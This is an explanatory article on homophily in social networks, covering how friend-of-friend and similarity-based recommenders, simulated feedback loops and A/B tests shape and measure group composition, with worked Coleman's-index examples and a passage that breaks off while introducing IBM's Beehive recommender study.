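# Homophily and recommendation algorithms: how suggested ties shape social groups, and how A/B tests can measure it

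## Homophily, recommendations and A/B tests: the basic ideas

Homophily is the pattern in which ties between people who are similar, for example in age, race or outlook, are more common than they would be if people mixed at random. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton named the pattern in 1954. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) reviewed the later evidence in *Birds of a Feather* and found homophily in nearly every kind of tie that researchers had studied, from marriage to merely appearing together in public. In the United States, race and ethnicity divided people most sharply, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. In one national survey they cite, only 8% of adults who named two or more confidants named anyone of another race, less than a seventh of the share expected if they had chosen confidants at random.

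Many ties now begin with a suggestion from software. A people recommender suggests accounts to connect with or follow, and a group recommender suggests groups or communities to join. Homophily seems to have persisted on online platforms, even though they made it easier to contact distant and dissimilar people. *Socializing Alone* (2026) describes friendships on these platforms as still dominated by selection on similarity. The usual way to measure how much of this comes from the users and how much from the suggestions is an A/B test, an experiment in which a company randomly assigns users to versions of a product and compares their outcomes.

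### Choice homophily and induced homophily

Choice homophily comes from people preferring similar others among those they meet, while induced homophily comes from whom they get to meet, through schools, workplaces, groups or a recommender. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, illustrate the difference with two professions. If most high school teachers are women and most investment bankers are men, friendships made at work will mostly be between people of the same gender, even if nobody cares about a colleague's gender. Formally, induced homophily is the amount that random mixing within each workplace would produce, given who works where, and choice homophily is any observed homophily beyond that.

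Researchers use these terms differently. Garip and Molina (2020) note that some call the induced part "homogeneity" and keep "homophily" for preference alone. McPherson and colleagues instead distinguish "baseline" homophily, which is what the make-up of the whole population would give, from "inbreeding" homophily, which is everything above that, including the effect of schools and workplaces. High inbreeding homophily therefore doesn't show that people strongly prefer their own kind.

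The induced part can be large. Kossinets and Watts analyzed a year of email, more than seven million messages, among 30,396 students, faculty and staff at a US university to see which pairs began writing to each other. Across all pairs, each extra point on a similarity score multiplied the odds of a new tie by 1.9, which made the most similar pairs about 50 times as likely to connect as the least similar. Among pairs who already shared a class or some other activity, similarity had no effect. Among pairs with a mutual acquaintance it still had an effect, but the factor was about four instead of 50. They studied only one university and inferred shared activities from bulk emails that both people received, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. They also point out that people choose many of their classes and clubs, so some of what counts as induced began as preference.

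Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2009), in *Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks*, tried to separate two sources of racial homophily with a model. In the model, students may meet others of their own race at a higher rate, and may also value same-race friendships more. Fitting it to US high school data, they estimated that a cross-race friendship was worth about 65 to 85 percent as much as a same-race one, with fairly small differences between racial groups. Meeting rates differed far more. White students showed almost no own-race bias in whom they met, while the bias for Black and Asian students was almost six times as large. Currarini and colleagues warn that these two estimates would include the effects of anything the model omits, such as an economic difference that correlates with race.

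Clubs and associations are the offline counterpart of the groups a recommender suggests. McPherson and colleagues report that the average man's membership in a voluntary association connected him to 37 fellow members, eight of them women, while the average woman's connected her to 29, four of them men. Someone who joins such a group without considering gender still ends up with mostly same-gender acquaintances.

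A preference for friends who share one trait can also segregate people by another. In *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks*, Eminente, Omodei and Starnini (2026) simulated a school of 60 students who cared about gender but not about race. Women made up 92% of the Black students and 16% of the White students. Cross-race ties fell to 23% of all ties, compared with 49% expected by chance. In real friendship data from European school classes, they also found that leaving sex out of the model inflated the estimated preference for friends of the same migration background, and more so where sex and background were more correlated. A recommender that ranks people by shared interests could plausibly separate genders or social classes in the same way, even if its data included neither attribute.

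### Why triadic closure can look like homophily

In triadic closure, two people who share a contact become connected themselves. Kossinets and Watts estimated that roughly 60% of new ties on the campus they studied formed this way, and about 30% joined people who shared a class or activity, with some overlap between the two.

Triadic closure and homophily are hard to tell apart in a single snapshot of a network because each can produce patterns that look like the other, as Peixoto (2021) explains in *Disentangling homophily, community structure and triadic closure in networks*. If people prefer their own type, three people of the same type will often all know each other, which creates triangles without triadic closure. If people befriend the friends of their friends, they form dense clusters that look like groups with something in common. For example, if Ana introduces two of her colleagues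 to each other, their new tie adds to any count of workplace homophily because they share an employer, even though they met through Ana.

A statistical model with no term for triangles will attribute ties between similar people to their similarity, even when the ties formed through a mutual friend. *Using Social Network Methods to Test for Assortment of Prosociality among Korean High School Students* includes a separate triangle term for this reason.

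Researchers can separate the two if they make some assumptions. Peixoto assumes that a network starts with ties that depend on group membership and then gains ties that close open triangles. An algorithm searches for the most plausible split of the observed ties into the two kinds. This takes only one snapshot of the network, provided that real networks form in roughly that way. Dano, Graham and Sbai Sassi (2026), in *Homophily and transitivity in dynamic network formation*, instead use several snapshots over time. They assume much less about similarity, allowing every pair of people to have its own fixed affinity, whatever its source. But the data may not contain enough information for their method, and they give an example in which even an ever larger network would not determine the answer.

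Dano and colleagues argue that a temporary intervention can change a network in the long run if people value shared contacts for their own sake, but that the change generally does not last if the clustering mostly reflects hidden similarities.

Triadic closure, in which two people with a mutual friend connect, can raise or lower the share of ties between similar people, depending on which pairs connect. In *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (2022), Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues studied a standard model in which same-type pairs connect with a higher probability than cross-type pairs. They proved that connecting a random unconnected pair with a mutual friend raises the share of cross-type ties, though by less than adding a tie between two random people would. Similar people with a mutual friend are often connected already, so cross-type pairs make up a larger share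 of these unconnected pairs than of existing ties. The proof assumes that each of these pairs is equally likely to connect. In *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (2018), Asikainen and colleagues used a model in which the preference for similar people also affects closure, and found that the two processes amplify each other. Which assumption suits a recommender depends on how it ranks friends of friends and on whom users accept, and researchers have explored this with simulated networks.

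### Measuring homophily against chance

The simplest measure of homophily is the share of ties that stay inside a group. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, list sixteen measures and warn that this one is unreliable for comparing networks with different group sizes. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2007), in *An Economic Model of Friendship*, illustrate the problem with two groups that make up 95% and 5% of a population, each with 96% of its friendships inside the group. The large group's share is close to the 95% expected by chance, while the small group's is far above the expected 5%.

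James Coleman's index, from 1958, corrects for this. Let H be the share of a group's tie-ends that lead back to the group, and let w be the group's share of the population, which is the share that chance mixing would produce. Then

Coleman's index = (H − w) / (1 − w)

The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the largest excess possible. A score of 0 means chance mixing, 1 means the group has no outside ties, and a negative score means fewer inside ties than chance would give. The large group above scores 0.20 and the small one 0.96.

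Suppose a platform has 100 users, 70 of type A and 30 of type B, with 45 ties inside B and 45 ties between A and B. B users hold both ends of each tie inside B and one end of each tie between the types. They therefore hold 2 × 45 + 45 = 135 tie-ends, of which 90 lead to other B users, so H is 90/135 = 0.667. The chance baseline is B's share of users, 0.30, and Coleman's index for B is (0.667 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.52.

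Suppose a recommender then produces 30 new ties that touch B, 24 of them inside B and 6 with A. B now has 69 inside ties and 51 outside ones, so the share becomes 138/189 = 0.730 and the index rises to 0.61. If only 15 of the 30 new ties had been inside B, the share would have stayed at 0.667, because half of the ties that touched B were already inside it. A recommender can therefore favour B users' own type well beyond chance and still leave the index unchanged.

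Currarini and colleagues computed an index of 0.69 for White students and 0.76 for Black students in a US high school that was 51% White and 38% Black. Asikainen and colleagues applied the index to class years in Facebook networks at US colleges. The values for a pair of neighbouring years differed widely between colleges. For example, they were 0.41 and 0.47 at American University, but 0.85 and 0.92 at Amherst.

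The index adjusts for a group's size but not for how active its members are. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) reports tests on synthetic networks with known homophily, where the index was too high for the majority and too low for the minority even when the groups were equally active. Eminente and colleagues use a version that accounts for activity, with a baseline in which everyone keeps their number of ties but picks partners at random.

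The choice of baseline matters in the worked example. Suppose there are also 180 ties inside A. B users then hold 135 of the 540 tie-ends, or 25%, and the starting index is 0.56 instead of 0.52. After the 30 new ties, they hold 189 of 600, or 31.5%, and the index is 0.61 on either baseline. Homophily rises by 0.05 when the baseline is B's share of tie-ends and by 0.09 on the other baseline, because part of the 0.09 rise came from B users having more ties.

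Choosing the groups after looking at the network is another source of error. Auerbach, Auerbach and McKenzie (2026), in *Post-selection inference for network structure*, generated a random network in which every pair had the same chance of a tie, then let a clustering algorithm pick out groups. The algorithm found a "core" with about 21% of its possible ties present, against 3% in the rest of the network. The researchers then built confidence intervals that allow for this kind of selection and applied them to 50 college Facebook networks. They still found evidence of homophily by graduation year and by student or faculty status, but none by gender, major or residence. A platform that wants to know whether its suggestions divide people by politics or workplace should fix those categories before it looks at the ties.

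### What a recommender adds

A friend-of-friend recommender automates triadic closure. It takes the contacts of a user's contacts, drops the people the user is already connected to, and ranks the rest, most simply by the number of shared contacts. A similarity recommender compares accounts directly. It may match the words people post, the employers and schools on their profiles, or lists of numbers that a machine-learning model has fitted to their behaviour, so that accounts with similar behaviour get similar lists. It can suggest people with no contact in common, based on any similarity it measures in its data.

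A group recommender scores communities, typically by how many of the user's contacts belong to them, how well the topic fits what the user reads, or which groups similar users have joined. Real systems often combine all of these signals. Accepting one suggestion can put a user within reach of thousands of strangers, so it may affect whom they meet much more than adding a single contact would.

A suggestion is not yet a tie. The platform has to show it, and the user has to accept it (on platforms with mutual friendship, the other person does too). Suppose the 30 new ties in the example came from 100 suggestions to B users, 40 of them showing other B users and 60 showing A users. If B users accepted 60% of the B suggestions and 10% of the A suggestions, the result is the 24 ties inside B and 6 outside. Changing either the mix of suggestions or the acceptance rates gives a different index:

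| Suggestions shown to B users | Acceptance by B users | New ties inside B | New ties with A | Coleman's index (0.52 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 B, 70 A | 30% of both types | 9 | 21 | 0.46 |
| 40 B, 60 A | 30% of both types | 12 | 18 | 0.49 |
| 30 B, 70 A | 60% of B, 10% of A | 18 | 7 | 0.58 |
| 40 B, 60 A | 60% of B, 10% of A | 24 | 6 | 0.61 |

With these numbers, acceptance accounts for most of the homophily, and the recommender's tilt towards B adds only 0.03 either way. Different numbers could reverse this. The two are also harder to separate on a real platform, because many recommenders learn from past acceptances. If B users mostly accept B users this month, next month's suggestions will contain more of them, and choice homophily turns into induced homophily.

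### What an A/B test measures

In the simplest A/B test, the company randomly assigns each user to the current version of the product (control) or a new one (treatment). Every user has two possible outcomes, one under each version, but only one can be observed. The average treatment effect is the mean difference between these two outcomes across all users. Because assignment is random, the control group's average is an unbiased estimate of what the treated group's average would have been under the current version, so the difference between the group averages is an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect. Comparing people who used a recommender with people who ignored it would not isolate the recommender's effect, since sociable people probably use it more and would have made more contacts anyway.

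Suppose 12% of 10,000 treated users make a new contact in a week, compared with 10% of 10,000 control users. The estimated effect is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 2.9.

That reading assumes that one user's assignment does not affect anyone else's outcome, which is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption. This is close to true when testing the colour of a button. It often fails for a people recommender, because a treated user who accepts a suggestion also gives a new contact to someone who may be in the control group. This is called interference, and one remedy is to randomize whole clusters of connected users.

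The company also has to decide which outcomes to compare. Engagement is what users do, such as clicks, accepted suggestions, messages and visits, and server logs record it for nearly everyone. Perceived usefulness is how useful users say a suggestion or feature is, usually in a survey. Fewer people answer surveys, and those who do may not be typical, but surveys can provide information that click data doesn't. For example, a user may accept a colleague's invitation out of politeness, or turn down a suggestion and still be glad to learn that the person exists. Group composition is who is connected or grouped with whom, by attributes such as politics, gender, class or workplace.

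Engagement and perceived usefulness are measured for each user, so it makes sense to average them within treatment and control, but group composition is a property of a network. A company can calculate the share of each user's contacts who are of the user's own type and average those shares. However, a new tie between a treated user and a control user changes the share for both, and the activity-based chance baseline depends on everyone's ties. The company wants to measure the launch effect, which is the difference between a network in which everyone has the recommender and one in which nobody does. An ordinary A/B test produces only one network, shaped by both versions.

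## When recommendations raise homophily and when they lower it: simulated networks

A people recommender uses the existing network to choose its suggestions, and the ties that people accept become part of the network it uses next. Over many rounds, this feedback loop could turn a slight tilt towards similar people into a strong one, or gradually remove it. Researchers mostly study the loop by simulation, partly because platforms generally keep their algorithms and data private (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022, *Link recommendations*). A simulation can also run the same network forward under several algorithms, which no platform can do with its real users.

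### The feedback loop, step by step

In each round, the recommender gathers candidates, often the contacts of a user's contacts, ranks them, and shows the user the top few. The user accepts some, and these new ties join the network before the next round. In some simulations, each new tie also replaces an old one.

Suppose a network has two groups of equal size, everyone has the same number of ties, and 80% of ties stay inside a group. A random contact of one of your random contacts is in your group if both steps stay inside a group (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both cross over (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so the probability is 68%. The probability that this person is in the other group is 32%, compared with 20% for your existing contacts. Drawing suggestions from friends of friends therefore lowers homophily, if nothing else intervenes.

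Users can reverse this when they choose whom to accept:

| How often users accept a cross-group suggestion, relative to a same-group one | Share of new ties that cross groups (20% of existing ties) |
|---|---|
| Equally often | 32% |
| 53% as often | 20% |
| A third as often | 14% |
| A quarter as often | 11% |

The ranking step can have the same effect. If the recommender shows cross-group candidates half as often as it would at random, and users accept them half as often, the new ties are the same as if one of the two steps alone had applied a factor of a quarter. Amplification can therefore enter at the ranking step, the acceptance step or both, and it repeats when the new ties become input in the last step.

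Simulation studies track both homophily and how much attention each group gets. They measure homophily as the share of ties inside a group, or with a measure corrected for group size, such as Coleman's index. For attention, "visibility" usually means a group's share of the most prominent accounts, and "exposure" means its share of all suggestions. Homophily and attention can change independently. If a recommender suggests the same few popular men to everyone, men's new ties will be more homophilous and women's less so, while women as a group become less visible.

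### Women's visibility on Instagram

In *Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks* (2018), Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau studied visibility on Instagram, using likes and comments collected from 550,000 users before the platform began suggesting accounts automatically (Martineau, 2018, *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*). Women made up 54% of the sample. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on a man's photo as on a woman's, while women were 1.1 times as likely to engage with other women's photos as with men's.

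The researchers then worked out whom two standard friend-of-friend methods would have suggested. The Adamic-Adar index counts two people's shared contacts, giving more weight to contacts who have few ties. The other method takes a two-step random walk from a user to a contact, then to one of that contact's contacts. Women held 48% of the accounts with at least ten connections in the original data, but 36% of the accounts that Adamic-Adar would suggest at least ten times and 30% of those that the random walk would. Martineau words these figures as percentages of all women, but the matching figures for men and women in the original data add up to 100, so they are more likely shares of the accounts above the threshold. Read the same way, women made up only 26% of the 0.1% of accounts that Adamic-Adar suggested most, and 28% for the random walk.

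The loss of visibility in this calculation came entirely from which accounts the algorithms picked, because no users accepted or rejected the recommendations. The calculation covers a single round on a network of likes and comments and uses approximations of common methods instead of Instagram's own system, so it can't show how large the effect would have been on the real platform.

The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) notes that men's stronger homophily remained after the researchers controlled for how much people posted. One reader of the article objected that people follow good pictures, so a small difference in quality could make the recommendations fair. This seems a reasonable objection to reading the original gap as bias. It is a weaker objection to the claim that recommendations amplified the gap, because the same accounts with the same pictures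 did worse once an algorithm picked whom to show.

Stoica and colleagues also proved a theorem about when such amplification happens. Their model has a minority group and a majority group. Each new account connects to an existing one, either at random or by copying someone else's link, and copying favours accounts that are already popular. A link between accounts in different groups forms only with some fixed probability. In the version with a recommender, existing accounts also gain links through two-step random walks, with the same probability for cross-group links.

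The number of accounts with k followers then falls off roughly as k to the power −β, where a larger β means fewer stars. Stoica (2023), in *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks*, gives the result as

β(minority, with recommender) > β(minority) > 3 > β(majority) > β(majority, with recommender)

Suppose β is 3.2 for the minority and 2.8 for the majority. Each tenfold rise in the follower count then multiplies the majority's relative advantage by about 2.5. If a recommender moved the exponents to 3.4 and 2.6, the factor would be about 6.3. The gap is therefore largest among the most popular accounts, which is why the researchers call it a glass ceiling.

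The theorem requires groups of unequal size, links that favour popular accounts, and homophily, because the recommender can only amplify an existing bias. When the groups are equally homophilous, the basic model predicts an advantage for the majority, but on Instagram women were the majority and men gained. Stoica attributes this to asymmetric homophily. A minority can gain the advantage if it favours its own members sufficiently more than the majority does, and the recommender then amplifies that advantage.

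### Five algorithms and two tipping points

Ferrara and colleagues generated directed networks of 1,000 accounts, 30% of them in the minority group, and varied each group's homophily separately between 0 and 1. A group at 0.5 is neutral. At 0.8, its members give their own group four times as much weight as the other group, and below 0.5 they prefer the other group, a pattern called heterophily. As in the Instagram model, popular accounts attracted more links.

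They ran five algorithms on these networks, none of which used group membership:

- Personalized PageRank takes random walks that keep restarting from the user, and suggests the accounts they visit most.
- Who-to-Follow, based on Twitter's system, uses such walks to find a small "circle of trust" and then suggests accounts that its members follow.
- Two-hop suggests the accounts that the largest number of the user's contacts follow.
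- Common-followed suggests accounts that follow many of the same accounts as the user. It works somewhat like collaborative filtering, which recommends films on the basis of similar viewers' choices.
- Node2vec represents each account as a list of numbers based on its position in the network, and suggests the account with the most similar list.

In each of 30 rounds, every account followed its top suggestion and dropped a random existing link. The outcome depended on both groups' starting homophily, and the algorithms fell into two families:

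| Starting homophily (majority, minority) | Personalized PageRank, Who-to-Follow, two-hop | Common-followed, node2vec |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | Minority loses visibility | Minority loses visibility, and the majority's share of in-group links overtakes the minority's |
| 0.8, 0.2 | Majority's in-group share keeps rising | The two groups' in-group shares become more alike |
| 0.2, 0.8 | Minority's in-group share keeps rising | The two groups' in-group shares become more alike |
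| 0.8, 0.8 | More links lead to the majority, and the minority loses visibility | Minority's in-group share slowly rises |
| 0.7, 0.9 | Minority's in-group links and visibility can rise | Minority's in-group share rises |

The three walk-based algorithms help the majority when both groups are equally homophilous, but a modest shift in homophily, to 0.7 for the majority and 0.9 for the minority, can make them help the minority. This tipping point lies somewhere between the last two rows. A second tipping point occurs when both groups prefer outsiders, where common-followed and node2vec reverse which group has the larger share of in-group links.

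Common-followed and node2vec have no such tipping point when both groups are homophilous. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that these two algorithms keep adding in-group links and so segregate the network. But in their more detailed results for the same networks, the majority's in-group share fell while the minority's rose. The majority had more than twice as many members, so a small fall in its share could offset a much larger rise in the minority's, and it's unclear whether the networks as a whole became more segregated.

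All five algorithms closed triangles, so clustering rose. All except node2vec also concentrated links on already popular accounts, as happened when Twitter launched Who to Follow. Ferrara and colleagues see node2vec as a promising alternative because it spread links more evenly. But its effect on the minority's in-group share suggests a trade-off, because matching people by their position in the network may reduce inequality between individuals while keeping more of a minority's links within the group.

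The recommender had a very strong influence in this simulation. An average account started with about 30 links and gained 30 more, all from the algorithm. On a real platform, people also find each other in other ways, so the changes would presumably be slower and smaller.

### When a minority gains exposure

Fabbri, Bonchi and colleagues (2020) came to a similar view of asymmetric homophily from larger networks. In *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities in People Recommender Systems*, they applied recommenders for one round and found that homophily within each group largely determined whether a minority gained or lost visibility. They then studied repeated rounds in a second paper.

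In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) started with 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, where a tie meant that one user had posted on another's wall. They divided users by age and rewired some ties to produce networks with different levels of homophily. In each of 20 rounds, a random 20% of users each received three suggestions from among their friends of friends.

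A sufficiently homophilous minority got more than its population share of suggestions under every recommender, while a heterophilous minority got less. The difference comes from how many existing links lead to each minority. In one network, the minority was 10% of users and sent half its links to its own members, while the majority sent 10% of its links to the minority, as chance would predict. If everyone has the same number of links, then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 14% of all links lead to the minority, more than its 10% share of users. In the heterophilous network, the minority was 30% of users but sent only 5% of its links to its own members. With the majority again linking at chance, the same calculation gives 22.5%, less than the minority's share of users. Recommenders that follow links therefore start out favoring the homophilous minority and disadvantaging the heterophilous one.

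The amount of amplification depended on the ranking method. Collaborative filtering raised a homophilous minority's exposure quickly and then levelled off, while SALSA, the random-walk method behind Twitter's recommender, kept raising it through all 20 rounds. Adamic-Adar and a baseline that picked friends of friends at random had much less effect. The baseline's result suggests that most of the amplification came from the ranking, not from using friends of friends as candidates.

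A minority can gain exposure without most of its members benefiting, and without more contact between groups. In the network with the 10% minority, the 1% of its members with the most followers received more than 75% of the exposure after five rounds, under the algorithms with the strongest effects. Fabbri and colleagues counted whom the algorithms suggested, not who saw the suggestions, so the extra suggestions could have gone mainly to other members of the minority.

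### Why triadic closure can integrate a network

Abebe and colleagues found that triadic closure can make a network more mixed, while Asikainen and colleagues found that it amplifies homophily. The two-group example can show how both findings can be right.

Let x be the number of cross-group ties for every same-group tie, so that x is 0.25 when 80% of ties stay inside. A friend of a friend is in your own group if neither step or both steps cross over, with a weight of 1 + x², and in the other group if exactly one step does, with a weight of 2x. If users accept cross-group suggestions at a times the rate of same-group ones, then the number of new cross-group ties for every new same-group tie is

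2ax / (1 + x²)

Homophily rises if this is below x, which happens when

a < (1 + x²) / 2

With x at 0.25, the threshold is 0.53, as in the table above. Abebe and colleagues assume that all open triangles are equally likely to close, so a is 1. This is above the threshold whenever there is any homophily, so homophily falls. In the model of Asikainen and colleagues, people have the same preference for similar others whether they meet them at random or through a friend. If random meetings and this preference had produced the existing ties, a would equal x, which is below the threshold when x is less than 1, so homophily would rise.

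Abebe and colleagues tested this by changing the acceptance rule in a version of Asikainen's model. At each step a person meets either a random stranger or a friend of a friend, and a tie forms with a probability that depends on whether the two are similar. They kept the preference for similar strangers but made people equally willing to accept similar and dissimilar friends of friends. Triadic closure then reduced segregation. The acceptance rule seems to be the most important difference between the two papers, and which rule people actually follow is an empirical question.

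Whether friend-of-friend suggestions raise or lower homophily also depends on which ties would form without them. In the example, 20% of existing ties cross groups, compared with 32% of friend-of-friend suggestions and 50% of random pairs. Replacing random introductions with friend-of-friend suggestions would therefore increase homophily, even though the new ties would be more mixed than the old ones. Abebe and colleagues also consider a baseline that favours similar people. In the example, friend-of-friend suggestions would have the same effect on homophily as this baseline if it added 2.1 same-group ties for every cross-group one. Existing ties have a ratio of four to one, so if users would otherwise keep forming ties like those, friend-of-friend suggestions would reduce homophily.

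In another of their models, the network grows as newcomers join. Each newcomer first makes some friends, mostly similar ones, and then adds friends of those friends. Suppose there are two types, and a newcomer starts with four similar friends and one dissimilar one, then adds five friends of friends, four of them through the similar friends. Their formula gives a long-run share of cross-type friendships of 29%, compared with 20% without the second phase. They fitted the model to citations between research papers, treating fields of study as types, and estimated that triadic closure accounted for only 3–5% of the integration there. Choosing which papers to cite may differ from choosing friends, however.

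In the same model, a platform raises integration if its suggestions to newcomers make their initial friends more mixed, and later arrivals spread some of the effect through friends of friends. The effect still fades if the platform stops making such suggestions. With the numbers above, about a fifth of it would remain after the network had grown tenfold, compared with a tenth without triadic closure.

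The following table sets out how the studies differ:

| Study | Which ties or suggestions it adds | Whom users accept | What the researchers compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram data | Friends of friends, ranked by two algorithms | No acceptance step | Connections before any suggestions |
| Stoica's growth model | Two-step random walks | Similar people more often | Growth without a recommender |
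| Ferrara and colleagues | Top suggestion of five algorithms | Everyone | The same network at the start |
| Fabbri and colleagues | Ranked friends of friends | Depends on position in the list, not similarity | Minority's population share, and random friends of friends |
| Asikainen and colleagues | Random friends of friends | Similar people more often | Random meetings with the same preference |
| Abebe and colleagues | Random friends of friends | Everyone equally | The network before, or other kinds of new ties |

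Biased acceptance can't explain all the disagreement. Women lost visibility in the Instagram data without any acceptance step, and Ferrara and colleagues saw some groups become more closed even though every user accepted every suggestion. In both cases an algorithm ranked the candidates, whereas Abebe and colleagues assume that all open triangles are equally likely to close. Their result therefore applies to a recommender only if both its ranking and its users treat similar and dissimilar friends of friends almost equally. The random baseline that Fabbri and colleagues used comes closest to this and produced little disparity.

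The glass-ceiling theorem is limited in a different way, because it uses the same probability for cross-group links with and without the recommender. It therefore doesn't cover homophilous networks whose users freely accept cross-group suggestions. Abebe and colleagues consider this case, in a model with no especially popular accounts. They prove that closing a random open triangle in a homophilous network makes the minority more central, on a measure that scores people highly if their contacts also score highly. In Stoica's model, where popular accounts attract new links, the minority instead loses visibility, which suggests that popularity is a large part of what harms minorities there.

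### Whom people accept

Mosleh and colleagues (2021) measured biased acceptance in *Shared Partisanship Dramatically Increases Social Tie Formation in a Twitter Field Experiment*. They created accounts that looked like real people and identified as Democrats or Republicans, then randomly assigned 842 Twitter users to receive a follow from one of them. Users were about three times as likely to follow back an account that shared their party, and this held for both Democrats and Republicans. Because the assignment was random, the difference can't come from whom the users would normally have met.

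A ratio of three to one means that a is about a third. The threshold in the example is never below a half, so at this rate friend-of-friend suggestions would raise political homophily whatever its starting level. But the users in this experiment were responding to strangers who had followed them, and politics was visible on the profiles. They might care less about politics if the platform suggested a friend of a friend.

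Some evidence suggests that a mutual contact makes people less selective. In the university email data of Kossinets and Watts, similarity had a far weaker effect between people with a mutual acquaintance than between people without one. The effect was still about fourfold, although Abebe and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Kossinets and Watts in support of unbiased closure. The fourfold figure compares the most and least similar pairs, so the difference between an average similar pair and an average dissimilar one would be smaller. The bias may also depend on the trait. The gender ratios of 1.2 and 1.1 on Instagram were far smaller than the threefold partisan difference on Twitter.

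Simulation studies have mostly left this issue out. Fabbri and colleagues tried four rules for how users choose: taking the first suggestion, picking one at random, favouring those near the top, or mixing the three. The results hardly changed, and Ferrara and colleagues cite that paper as one reason for having simulated users accept every suggestion. But as Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge, none of the four rules depends on whether the suggested person is similar, so the test provides little evidence about the kind of selectivity that Mosleh and colleagues found.

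### When opinions change along with ties

Whom people follow might change their political opinions, but not their gender or age. Cinus and colleagues (2022) simulated people recommenders on networks where users also influence each other's opinions. They found that recommenders can significantly increase echo chambers, but only if the network is already considerably homophilous. If it already contains echo chambers, recommenders make almost no further difference. Both results held under two quite different models of opinion change. A platform that tests a recommender on users who are already sharply divided might therefore find no effect, even if the recommender helped to divide them earlier.

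Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, studied what happens when a recommender mixes the two kinds of similarity. In their April 2026 model, each user i has an opinion that can be any positive or negative number. The chance that the recommender connects i to j is

w × (opinion similarity of i and j) + (1 − w) × (structural similarity of i and j)

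Two users have higher opinion similarity when their opinions are closer, and higher structural similarity when they have more mutual contacts. Each similarity is divided by its total over all users i isn't yet connected to. Each also has its own exponent, which controls how strongly the recommender favours the most similar candidates. Similarity has no effect when the exponent is 0, the chance of being suggested is proportional to similarity when it is 1, and larger values concentrate suggestions on the closest matches.

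In each round, every user accepts one suggested tie and drops a random existing one. Everyone then updates their opinion by combining their old opinion with the average influence of their contacts, with a limit on how much any extreme contact can count. Under the chosen settings, a connected network with fixed or random ties always ends in consensus, so any lasting disagreement in the model comes from the recommender.

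When the recommender responded weakly to both kinds of similarity, everyone ended up agreeing, though often on an extreme opinion. Once its response passed a certain strength, the network polarized whatever the value of w. Recommending mainly by opinion split the network into two groups of similar size with opposite views and no ties between them, while recommending mainly by mutual contacts produced one large group and many small ones. The transition came at an exponent of about 1 with opinion similarity and at a higher one with structural similarity, so the network stayed connected under a wider range of settings when suggestions relied on mutual contacts.

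In a second set of runs, the recommender responded strongly to opinion and only weakly to mutual contacts, with a structural exponent below 1. Opinions were least extreme at intermediate mixes, with w between about 0.5 and 0.75, where the network held two sizeable camps that still had ties to each other. With more weight on opinion, the camps drifted apart and became more extreme. With w below about 0.5, everyone ended up on the same side.

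This agrees in part with Abebe and colleagues, because suggestions through mutual contacts kept the groups connected when used in moderation. With w at 0, the model becomes that of Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), who found that recommending by network structure alone can polarize opinions. The difference from Abebe and colleagues is probably due to the strength of the ranking. Their theorem treats all open triangles equally, while a high exponent sends most suggestions to people who already share many contacts and are usually in the same cluster.

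Bachmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily* that triadic closure reduced segregation but increased inequality in the number of ties people had, even when closure itself depended on similarity and popularity. A friend-of-friend recommender could therefore bring two groups closer together while sending most of the new ties to a few popular people, so an evaluation would need to measure both outcomes.

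A feedback loop can also run without any new ties. Akpinar and Fazelpour (2024), in *Authenticity and exclusion*, simulated a recommender for posts on a fixed network. Majority and minority users were equally interested in work but had different interests outside it. The recommender favoured posts by people the user had interacted with before. Majority users interacted less with minority users' posts about other topics, and over time this made the minority's posts about work less visible to them too. Minority users whose interests resembled the majority's kept more of their visibility. If a people recommender also uses past interactions to rank candidates, it could likewise be less likely to suggest a useful professional contact who doesn't share the user's hobbies.

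Akpinar and Fazelpour also cite earlier simulations in which corrections meant to make a people recommender treat groups fairly seemed to work at first but did not prevent bias from building up over time. A short A/B test could plausibly miss this buildup, since it would mostly measure the first few rounds.

Dantas Franco and colleagues studied only simulated users, and their results depend on how they assumed opinions spread. These users accept every recommendation, so all the preference for like-minded people comes from the ranking. If real users are as selective about politics as those in the Twitter experiment, a platform would probably have to give opinion similarity less weight than the model suggests to keep its groups connected.

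## IBM's employee network: four ways of suggesting colleagues

In simulations, the researcher sets the rule by which users accept suggestions. IBM observed real responses in 2008, when it tested people recommenders on employees who used Beehive, its internal social networking site. Employees posted photos, lists and status messages there and connected with colleagues. *Make New Friends, but Keep the Old* (Jilin Chen, Werner Geyer and colleagues, 2009) compared four recommenders by asking users what they thought of the suggestions and, in a separate test, recording what users did with them. *The network effects of recommending social connections* (Daly, Geyer and Millen, 2010) examined the networks that the four recommenders produced. Together, the papers provide early data on perceived usefulness, engagement and group composition from the same site.

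### From one widget to four algorithms

IBM's researchers had already built a people recommender for another employee site, Fringe. *Do you know?* (Guy, Ronen and Wilcox, 2009) describes a widget that showed employees one colleague at a time, with detailed reasons for the suggestion. Over four months, it greatly increased the number of connections. *Social Recommender Systems* (Guy, 2022) reports that more employees sent invitations and that the average employee sent more. Employees could already connect on Fringe before the widget, but one user admitted to being "a lazy social networker" who had needed the push. The researchers compared the site before and after the launch, so other changes could have contributed. Use of the widget later fell sharply, as the novelty wore off and employees ran out of people to add.

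The engine behind that widget, SONAR, became one of the four algorithms on Beehive:

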